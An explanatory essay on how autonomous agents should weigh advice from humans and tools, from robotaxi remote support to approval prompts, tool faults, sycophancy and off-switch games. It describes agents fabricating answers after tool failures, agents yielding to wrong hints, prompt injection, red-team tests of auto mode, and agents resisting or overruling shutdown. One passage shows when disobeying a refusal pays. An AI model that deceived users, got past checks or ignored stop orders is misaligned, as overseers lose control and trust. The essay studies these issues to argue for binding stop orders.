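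Adding staff to handle bursts of requests is expensive. When requests are independent, the number of spare workers needed for peaks grows only with about the square root of the workload. In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) model remote support centres that receive requests in large batches, and find that the number of workers needed grows in proportion to the batch size. Their batches come mainly from a system that sends several possible futures of one car to different workers at once, but they note that the mathematics also applies to bursts of requests.

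Preventing the cars from asking the same question hundreds of times takes less work than answering it each time. Once staff know that the power is out across a district, another confirmation that a signal there is dark has almost no value. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives its cars this information in advance, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. If marking the area removed four out of five of the 120 requests a minute from cars inside it, the total would drop to 104 a minute, which the 70 workers could handle. But one wrong mark would mislead every car in the area, so a car should still obey any signal it can see working.

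The order in which staff answer requests also matters. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. Waymo has since told the city that it has a triage system, according to SFCTA. Waymo declined to say how long its stopped cars had obstructed traffic.

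### Wording the question

There is little direct experimental evidence on how an agent should word its questions, but we can work out the value of an answer for different kinds of question.

A yes-or-no question is quick to answer, but it can only divide the possibilities into two groups. An agent choosing among four equally likely options needs two well-chosen yes-or-no questions, or one multiple-choice question, to find the right one. Dong and colleagues used only these two closed types so that their method could list every possible answer and calculate its value. They didn't test whether people answer closed questions better than open ones. An open question is more useful when the truth may not be on the agent's list, although the agent then has to interpret the reply. Ren and colleagues' fifth option combines the two formats by letting a person who chooses it describe the right action.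 Every question should ask about only one thing, unlike the question in Austin, where "No" could have meant two things.

Showing the adviser the agent's own guess can make the answer less informative. Suppose the corridor robot says that it favours the left corridor, and half the time the 80% adviser agrees without looking. The robot's success rate is then 75%, compared with 80% if it had kept its guess to itself. If the adviser agrees, the robot's belief in "left" should rise to only 78%, instead of 90%. But an adviser who sees the guess may notice what the agent has misunderstood. The robot could get both benefits by asking first and revealing its guess afterwards.

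Showing how confident the agent is may not help much. In the experiments in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), language models placed pieces with help from a partner and asked more often when they were uncertain, but their uncertainty only weakly predicted their mistakes. A wrong placement had a higher uncertainty score than a correct one 55–66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Flagging every placement with above-median uncertainty would have caught 57–68% of the wrong ones, but also flagged 41–48% of the correct ones. An agent can also show its uncertainty by listing the options that survived a conformal cutoff, but *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that researchers still lack a deep understanding of how people use such lists.

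Letting an adviser answer "I can't tell" keeps the agent from mistaking guesses for knowledge. Suppose an adviser sees the corridors clearly in 60% of images and is always right about those, but has to guess in the rest. If the adviser must always choose a corridor, a robot that follows the answers is right 80% of the time. If the adviser may say "I can't tell", and the robot's own judgement is right in 70% of those cases, the robot is right 88% of the time overall. This calculation assumes that advisers admit when they are guessing. Some might also say "I can't tell" to avoid blame or save effort, so a company using them would need to check how often each adviser gives that answer on clear images.

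An agent can ask for an observation ("are the red lights flashing?") or a decision ("should I go?"). An observation is easier to combine with what the agent already knows, and it doesn't depend on the adviser seeing the rest of the scene. The drone study by Burks and colleagues offers some support for this, since the people who did badly often tried to direct the drone instead of reporting what they saw. But that was their own choice, so the study doesn't prove that wording a question differently would help. Asking for a decision is better when the adviser knows something that is hard to put into a short factual answer, such as how local police usually direct traffic around a crash.

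An observation can also stay useful longer than a judgment about what to do. Once someone confirms that a traffic signal is dark, other cars can use that answer for as long as the power is out. But each car has to ask again whether it is safe to go, because the answer may be out of date within seconds.

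## Human guidance and tool outputs in language-model agents

The corridor robot could weigh an answer with a short calculation because it had a figure for how often its adviser was right. A language-model agent rarely has such a figure. In this kind of agent, a language model (software trained to produce text) chooses each action, such as opening a web page or running a command on a computer. The guidance it receives is also text, and comes with no measure of its reliability.

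### Everything arrives as text

Suppose someone asks an agent to book the cheapest refundable flight to Lisbon. Before the agent acts, its model receives what amounts to one long document containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a travel policy from the company's files, the output of a flight-search tool and perhaps a note from another agent that has checked the calendar. Markers show which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool.

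A marker identifies the channel a text came through but doesn't show whether the text is right. If a tool fetches a web page, text written by a stranger gets the tool's marker. The page may contain a sentence that looks like an order, such as "forward this file to the address below". Hiding orders in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection, and it works when the agent treats the hidden text as a command instead of as information.

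The software between the tool and the model adds little to a failed result. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed programs that run language models and gateways that route requests to them, and found none that rewrote or annotated a failed tool result. Some kits for building agents do more. Google's can retry a failed tool up to three times with guidance for the model, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets developers add context after a failed call. But these features work only when a call visibly fails, so a flight-search tool that returns last week's price without an error message wouldn't trigger them.

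### Hints that leave something out

Many instructions are correct but incomplete. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which the goal, a constraint or the context is missing or ambiguous. An ambiguous statement is a sort of incomplete hint, so comparing the two conditions gives a rough idea of how much an incomplete hint helps. The table shows how much lower success rates were when information was missing than when it was ambiguous.

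| What is unclear | Gap in success rate | Estimated gap after clarification |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Context | 8.4 points | 5.3 points |
| Constraint | 33.7 points | 33.6 points |

The gap is by far the largest for constraints. An agent given a vague rule such as "be careful with the old files" at least knows that a rule exists. The comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of hints, though, because an ambiguous instruction can also mislead an agent.

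The last column shows estimated results if the agents had received the information they requested. When the goal was unclear, clarification would have raised the success rate by an estimated 15.3 points on average. It would have done little about broken constraints, probably because agents can tell when a goal is unclear but have no reason to ask about a rule they've never heard of. These estimates are weaker evidence than runs in which somebody answered the agents' questions.

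A missing detail may also help less if it arrives late. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personas, who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, agents met 61% of these requirements when the original request included them, but only 10 of 33 when they had to ask. On tasks that involved taking an action, they met 14 of 20 after asking. The numbers are small, and agents tended to ask on tasks that were already difficult, so lateness may explain only part of the difference.

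### When the hint is wrong

A wrong hint can make a model abandon a correct answer that it has already worked out. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, did a simple sum correctly, then changed its answer to match the user's wrong one, reasoning that "maybe Tom found one marble". It followed wrong hints on 24–32% of the easier problems and on none of the hard ones. On the hard problems it made its own mistakes and couldn't invent reasoning that led to the user's answer, so ignoring a wrong hint can reflect a lack of ability rather than better judgment.

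More recent models still tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) followed each exercise with a user's opinion about the answer and a reason for it. In one version, the reason came from a wrong answer that a strong model had given, so it was mistaken but plausible. Accuracy fell in every model configuration, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

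By contrast, *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that a user's mistaken belief hardly changed the share of correct answers from Doubao, a ByteDance model, when reasoning was switched on. This happened in no other setting, and all three models tested sometimes adopted the user's mistake. It is unclear whether Doubao is better at resisting wrong hints in general or whether factual questions suit it.

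The wording of a challenge also matters. Every model in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gave way more often when the user named a wrong answer than when the user only objected. This complicates some older comparisons, such as the one in SycEval, a test of sycophancy. One SycEval prompt expresses doubt about the model's answer after the model has given it, and another suggests a wrong answer beforehand. Only the second names an answer, so a difference between their results could come from the timing or from the naming. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) separates these effects by adding a challenge that names the wrong answer after the model has responded.

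It can be reasonable for a model to give more weight to a user's doubt when the user names an answer. "I think it's 19" carries more information than "are you sure?", and users are often right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time by itself and its users are right 90% of the time. If the model always adopts the user's answer, it will be right 90% of the time in practice but score zero on a test made up entirely of wrong hints. If it ignores every hint, it will get a perfect score for resistance on that test but be right only 80% of the time in practice. A test therefore has to include correct hints to distinguish good judgement from rejecting every hint.

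Most of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer. There is much less on plans with many steps, but *PersonaCUABench* provides some. About 9% of the answers that agents received to their questions conflicted with the task. The average score was 0.14 in those cases and 0.29 in the others. The conflicting answers could plausibly have caused this difference, but they may also have been more common on difficult tasks.

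### Tool results that fail quietly

Tools fail in ways that people rarely do. A database can time out, or it can return a wrong number in the right format. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) introduced both kinds of fault into the tools of six models, over 1,920 trials. The agents noticed a problem 91.3% of the time when the tool gave an error message, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a plausible wrong value.

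The models also reported problems in 26.8% of trials in which nothing was wrong, which makes their warnings hard to use. If one trial in twenty contained a silent fault, only about 10% of the reported problems would be real. The reasoning versions of the models detected fewer faults than the standard versions. They changed their plans more often, but this didn't improve their recovery.

The harm was less clear than the missed faults suggest. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. A moderate loss from another fault would have been hard to detect, because two runs of the same task agreed only 63.3% of the time even without a fault.

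*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports more worrying results. Agents recovered correctly in 19–68% of the runs with faults, and 6–26% of those runs ended with a confident answer that the agent had made up. When an agent instead reports that the data is unavailable, the user can look elsewhere. Agents usually went wrong when they first read the faulty data and accepted it, before they had retried anything or lost track of their goal.

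Models differ a lot in how well they handle faulty tool results. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a workbench that records an agent's real tool results and then reruns the agent with one result altered, for instance by substituting a week-old value. Once the agent departs from its original course, later calls go to the real tools. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77, so it failed almost three times as often. Most failures were silent here as well.

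Better reasoning alone can't solve all of this. If a tool is the agent's only source for a price, and the wrong price is as plausible as the right one, the agent can't detect the error by reasoning. The car in Austin had the same problem with the answer "No". In such cases, an agent needs a second source or a fact that contradicts the wrong value.

### Whether agents ask

An agent that lacks information can often ask the user, but the leading models in HiL-Bench mostly failed to do so. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing, and could question the user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through the work and Claude halfway through, by which time an agent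 may have done a lot of work based on a wrong guess.

Newer models still don't reliably ask for missing information. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, where users most often left something out, GPT-6 Astra asked in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. The tasks differ from those in the earlier experiment, so the percentages can't show whether models are getting better or worse.

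Many of the questions were also poor. Of 609 questions in *PersonaCUABench*, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement. In comparisons of the same task with and without a question, four models did better with a question and five did worse.

An agent is also sometimes right not to ask. The tasks in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* include gaps in information that an agent can sensibly fill by itself and gaps that lead to failure. A question is useful only if the missing information matters and the user can supply it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies both conditions in software tasks and trains models to ask questions that meet them.

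Training seems able to change when agents ask questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to ask before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. On a mixture of vague and complete instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. The second figure is more useful because an agent that always asked would score 100% on the first.

### What an approval is worth

Sometimes an agent has already chosen an action and asks a person only for permission. Claude Code used to do this by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an early company figure that users approved 93% of prompts. By August 2026 the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode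 is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 3% of the commands were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected exactly those would also approve 97%, and every approval would be trustworthy. To judge whether people are careless, we also need to know how often they approve dangerous commands.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it was measuring. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

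The information in an approval depends on the ratio between two probabilities:

P(approve | safe) / P(approve | dangerous) ≈ 0.97 / 0.864 ≈ 1.12.

An approval therefore multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.12. The table uses an assumed rate of one dangerous command in a hundred before review.

| Reviewer | Share of dangerous commands approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
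|---|---|---|---|
| Testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 1.12 | 0.89% |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 1.02 | 0.98% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 11% | at most 9 | at least 0.11% |

The first two rows combine the 97% approval rate from real users with rates from testers who had no code of their own at stake. Real users might be more careful with their own files, or they might be more tired. The limits in the last row are for an automated check that never blocks a safe command, which is too generous an assumption.

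A rejection is much more informative than an approval. On these figures, a dangerous command is about 4.5 times as likely to be rejected as a safe one, so a rejection would raise the chance of danger from 1% to 4.4%. An agent should obey the rejection and also treat similar commands as more likely to be dangerous. It should hardly change its belief after an approval, and it should not take more risks because of a long run of approvals.

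People pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections will have been about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. Asking someone once about a plan may well be a better use of their attention than asking fifty times about its steps.

Anthropic has made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for most individual and team users. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. Among real sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted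 sessions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### What a less capable adviser can add

The testers were much weaker reviewers than auto mode, but they could still have helped by catching dangerous commands it missed. They caught six of those 116. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that got past auto mode were evidently hard for people to spot too. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

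Older research found a similar problem across many tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining the two tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. These experiments used much older systems, and typically a person received advice from the machine and then made the final choice. The results therefore leave open how well a capable agent could use advice from a person.

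In principle, such an agent loses nothing by listening to advice if it weighs the advice correctly. Suppose an agent is 99% likely to be right in nine cases out of ten and 59% likely to be right in the remaining tenth, which makes it right 95% of the time overall. If it follows a person who is right 70% of the time only in that uncertain tenth, its accuracy rises to 96.1% and its errors fall by more than a fifth. Following the person in every case would lower its accuracy to 70%. The gain depends on the agent recognising its uncertain cases and on the person remaining 70% accurate in them. It may vanish if these cases are just as hard for the person, as seems to have happened with the dangerous commands.

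Current practice at Google suggests that human guidance still matters. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research and reported that humans remain involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, gives figures from Google DeepMind for September. AI completed 91.3% of code changes, but only 11.9% of requests to merge code counted as fully autonomous. The other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the work or rewrite parts of it.

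That figure measures how often people took part, which can differ from how often the AI needed them. Huxiu explains that a request counted as autonomous if it took fewer than three rounds of human instruction. An engineer who sent three short messages about naming conventions would have moved a change into the 88%, even if the code already worked. A change could also count as autonomous even if an engineer supplied its central idea in two messages. To find out how much the guidance helped, Google would have to run some of the same tasks without it.

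In mathematics, a person's contribution can come early and still matter. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. In his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

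The account is consistent with an adviser who knows less about the details but has a good sense of where to look. A hint about direction can spare the agent an enormous search, even if the adviser can't follow the rest of the work. But the account is one person's recollection of one success. Nobody has reported what Claude would have found without the hints, or how many equally promising hints from other mathematicians led nowhere.

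Bad hints were also unusually safe here because the proof is in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. A wrong hint could waste time but couldn't make a false proof pass. People still had to check that the proof was about the right statement. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers then used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved this statement, and several programs checked the proof itself.

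Similarly, in everyday tasks, a user who wants a flight to Lisbon may be worse than the agent at searching for fares, but is the authority on whether a six-hour stopover is acceptable. An agent can get better at guessing such preferences, but the user still has the final say on them.

### Labels, checks and training

One remedy is to label text by its source and how far the agent should trust it. Anthropic's software scans web pages, files and tool results for signs of prompt injection, and adds a warning before the model reads anything suspicious. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tested 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, when its automatic review was on, and 19.03% of the time when it had full access.

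These results show little about the effect of labels alone. Auto mode also checks whether each action matches what the user wanted, and most of the resistance came from the models themselves, since Anthropic's latest models let through only 0.09% of the attacks even without the extra safeguards. The test also left out the protections in each company's own browser tools, and OpenAI had released a new version of its review system by the time Anthropic published the results.

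Instructing a model to be wary of the user's beliefs takes fewer resources than a scanner. In the study of Chinese models, an instruction against sycophancy raised the share of correct answers from Qwen, Alibaba's model, by up to 7.2 percentage points. The study added this instruction only to questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief, so it doesn't show whether the instruction also makes Qwen more likely to reject correct beliefs.

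Checking guidance against the environment has better support, but the method matters. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a prompt that told agents to check each tool call did not close the gap between obvious and quiet faults. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* had more success with a second language model as a monitor, which compared the agent's work with the tools' structured output and told the agent what to correct. This increased correct recoveries and reduced fabrication. The monitor probably worked better because it had specific records to compare, whereas the prompt only made the same model reread text it had already found plausible.

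Like any other adviser, a checker can make mistakes when it sees only part of the situation. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode by writing dangerous actions into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or contained unsaved work. The checker then missed 7% of all the attacks, down from 12%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

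A third remedy is to train on a mixture of good and bad advice, but direct tests of it are hard to find. A model trained only on wrong hints would learn to ignore hints, and one trained only on right hints would learn to obey them. The examples would also need to show what each adviser could see, and whether the adviser had looked or was guessing. If 70% of the hints were right and nothing distinguished them from the rest, the model could learn only the average, which is the mistake the corridor robot made when it applied one reliability figure to both corridors.

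The title of *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* indicates that a model can pick up the habit of agreeing from data that look neutral, so removing examples of flattery from the training data may not be enough to prevent this. A developer would therefore have to test the trained model with right and wrong hints rather than rely on inspecting the examples.

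## Stop orders from a person who knows less than the agent

People fit machines with emergency stop buttons so that the machines will stop without weighing the order first. An agent told to stop by a person who sees only part of the situation could instead weigh the order like any other doubtful advice, and carry on if it seemed mistaken. Research on AI systems that might resist shutdown helps explain when such an agent would obey anyway, and why a designer might want it to obey even when it calculates that carrying on would be better.

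### Why an agent might keep its off switch

An agent with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot for which this reason disappears. The robot wants whatever is best for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off.

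Without the person, the best the robot can expect is the larger of 0 and E[U], the average value of acting. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, they allow the action when U is positive and prevent it when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This is another case of the value-of-information theorem, with the person's decision as the free information. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

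Suppose the robot plans to clear a desk. It estimates an 80% chance that this will please the owner, a gain of 10 points, and a 20% chance that it will throw away papers the owner needs, a loss of 20. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the owner will prevent the loss. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the owner will be pleased, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9, so it still has a reason to wait, but a much weaker one.

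### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the owner sometimes gives the wrong answer, whatever is on the desk. The robot that is 80% sure should still wait if the owner is wrong less than a third of the time, but the robot that is 99% sure should wait only if that rate is below about 2%. A robot that is 99% sure because it is overconfident would therefore bypass an owner who is right 97% of the time.

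Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisy-rational model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how quickly that chance rises with U. A correction is a decision by the person that goes against what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections were random. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections aren't random, and it is large when the robot is unsure and the person's decision depends strongly on how good the action is.

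Letting a person stop an agent can make the outcome worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

A designer could make a robot wait more often by making it less sure of what people want. But in simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

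The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could find out another way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this assumption among the conditions for the robot's deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and sufficiently rational decisions by the person.

### What blind obedience costs

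An off switch lets the person give only one order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives an order at every step and may disobey it. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, and the robot learns their preferences from the orders it has heard. For example, if the owner of a coffee machine has chosen decaf on thirty evenings in a row, an order for espresso at 11 p.m. may well be a mistake.

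"Should Robots be Obedient?" defines a robot's "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward it expects to earn compared with carrying out every order. If its model of the person is correct, the best possible robot never expects to earn less than it would by always obeying, and it obeys every order only if the person never gives a wrong one. In the paper's simulations, the robot's advantage grew as it learned, while its obedience fell until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. In the long run, its advantage was larger with people who made more mistakes, but it took longer to learn what they wanted.

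A wrong model of the person can reverse this result. When the robot's model left out something the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. For example, a coffee machine that takes no account of guests would treat an order for a visitor's espresso as a mistake. When the model included irrelevant factors, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that obeyed every order. A designer who isn't sure what matters to people should therefore include too many factors rather than too few.

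Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to detect a poor model. It obeys its first ten orders and checks how often it would have done the same using its own method. A robot using this method nearly always follows the first order it receives, so frequent disagreement suggests that its model is missing something. In that case, the robot keeps obeying. This check improved the performance of robots whose models were missing factors and didn't hurt the others. But ten orders are unlikely to reveal a factor that matters only in a rare emergency. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

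### The file-deletion game

In both of these models, the person knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files, and a software agent has written code to do it. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The code is either "legacy", which works only on version 1.0, or "modern", which works only on version 2.0. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely.

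| Payoff from running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

An agent can run a piece of code, drop it, or ask a person, whose answer it has to accept. The person knows whether the computer is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the agent knows whether the code is modern or legacy, but neither can tell the other. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails without doing much damage. Not running the code is worth 0.

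Suppose the agent always asks. If the person has version 1.0, running the code is equally likely to yield +3 or −5. The average is −1, so the person refuses. If the person has version 2.0, the code is equally likely to yield −1 or +5. The average is +2, so the person approves. The code therefore runs only when the person has version 2.0, and the average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

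The pair does better if the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person answers as before, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

| What the agent does | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always runs the code | 0.5 |
| Always asks | 1 |
| Runs legacy code, asks about modern code | 1.75 |
| Shares all information with the person | 2 |

Here the agent would do better to drop the legacy code than to ask the person about it, and it would do best to run the code without asking. The person refuses on version 1.0, where the code would have worked, and approves on version 2.0, where it fails.

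The same example shows how an agent that treated a stop order purely as evidence could ignore it. Suppose the agent could ask and then overrule the answer. Only a person with version 1.0 refuses, so the agent can infer from a refusal that legacy code will work. It would run legacy code after a refusal and drop it after an approval, and with modern code it would do as the person said. Its average payoff would be 2, as high as with full sharing. On these assumptions the agent is right to disobey, so anyone arguing for binding stop orders has to give reasons to doubt the assumptions.

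The agent can also reach 2 without disobeying anyone. If it can tell the person that the code is legacy code, the person will give the right answer every time. Garber and colleagues prove that whenever the agent can pass on everything it has observed, always letting the person decide is one of the best available policies.

### Why better information can mean less deference

The agent can also always leave the decision to the person if its own information adds nothing to what the person already has. It never needs to wait for the person if it already has all the information the person could add. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the whole truth.

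Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues prove that giving either side more information never lowers the best payoff the pair can reach. But a better-informed person doesn't always have more say. In a second version of the game, the agent sees whether its code is of type A or type B, and the operating system has three equally likely versions.

| Payoff from running the code | Type A | Type B |
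|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent should always ask. The person refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the full number, the agent should run type A without asking and ask only about type B. This gives an average of 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the agent always asked. Asking about type B lets the person block it on version 1.0, where it would be disastrous, and allow it on the other two versions. Asking about type A lowers the average because the person doesn't know the type of code and would also refuse type A on version 1.0, where it works.

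An agent that can send the person a message, but can't convey everything it knows, may also do best by asking less often than it would if it couldn't send a message.

These results assume that the person and the agent have the same goal, that getting the person's answer carries no penalty, that both know the rules and probabilities of the game, and that they play it once. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also point out that the payoffs may not capture everything the person cares about, so an agent that avoids shutdown to earn a higher payoff may still do something the person wouldn't want.

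### When the order never comes

A person who knows too little may also fail to give a stop order when one is needed. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, which the operator can't see from the floor. In this model, the robot can only go ahead or ask the operator, and can't cancel the plan itself.

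The retrieval is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so they would expect the retrieval to gain 49 points on average and would allow it if the robot asked. Asking would lose 100 points and the robot expects to gain nothing from it, so it goes ahead and will probably bring down the stack.

The problem disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, because the operator can then treat any question as a warning and stop the robot. If the robot asked about every retrieval, its questions would no longer signal a hazard, which may be part of the trouble with approval prompts in programming tools. Tong's model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when to use limited human oversight without assuming that the agent is unsure what people want.

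An agent can also change what the person sees, which can affect whether they order it to stop. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the person may have a reason to do so. It might hide incompatible software from a list because it has no other way to tell the person which programs will work. It might also change the options on display to learn what the person prefers, or leave out details that would make a mistake more likely.

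Free and reliable communication in both directions removes the first two reasons, though Emmons and colleagues point out that real communication takes effort and people may misunderstand it. The third can remain because it comes from the person's own errors. If the person sees only the agent's summary, nothing the summary leaves out can prompt them to order a stop. A separate camera or activity log would give them a chance to notice what the summary leaves out.

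### Why a stop order should bind anyway

An agent that decides whether to obey a stop order relies on its own model of what people want, which may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in this model can remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands. Suppose the programmers of the desk-clearing robot forgot that people sometimes need the papers on their desks. The robot is then certain that clearing the desk is good, so when the owner says "stop", it concludes that the owner has made a mistake. Further orders only lower its opinion of the owner's judgement, much as the earlier agent lost trust in a good adviser who contradicted it.

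*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together guarantee that an agent of this kind responds properly to shutdown requests. Two of these are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. Both could easily fail when the person is a remote worker with a different view of the scene. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result applies only to an agent that is already trying to do what is best for the person, and that building such an agent is still an open problem.

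A stop order is also evidence about the agent. Suppose 1% of agents have a serious fault they can't detect, and people stop sound agents in 5% of tasks and faulty ones in 50%. After a stop order, the chance that the agent is faulty rises from 1% to about 9%. If ignoring the order gains 1 point when the agent is sound and loses 100 when it is faulty, agents that ignore such orders lose about 8 points per order on average.

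A sound agent could do this calculation and would decide to stop, but a faulty one might calculate that it can't be faulty. The designer therefore has to do the calculation in advance and make the agent stop regardless of what it concludes. Carey argues for shutdown methods that assume less, for example that one small, verified module works correctly rather than that the agent's entire model of human goals is right.

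### The costs of a binding order

Sometimes the person will be wrong and the agent right. In the file-deletion game, an agent that always lets the person decide earns 1 on average instead of 1.75. In practice, the agent can often recover part of this loss by stopping first, then explaining what the person has missed and asking them to withdraw the order. This works only if the opportunity still exists by then.

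An agent that must obey only stop orders also gives up less than one that must obey every order. It can still refuse an order to start something or to drive faster, so it keeps much of the autonomy advantage that Milli and colleagues describe.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the desirable shutdown behaviour may depend on the circumstances. For a driverless car on a freeway, "stop" should usually mean pulling over at the next safe place, and a robot arm holding a heavy load should put it down first. Designers can define such procedures beforehand, so that the agent must stop when ordered but has some choice about how. They should also set a time limit, because a faulty agent could otherwise keep looking for a safer place to stop.

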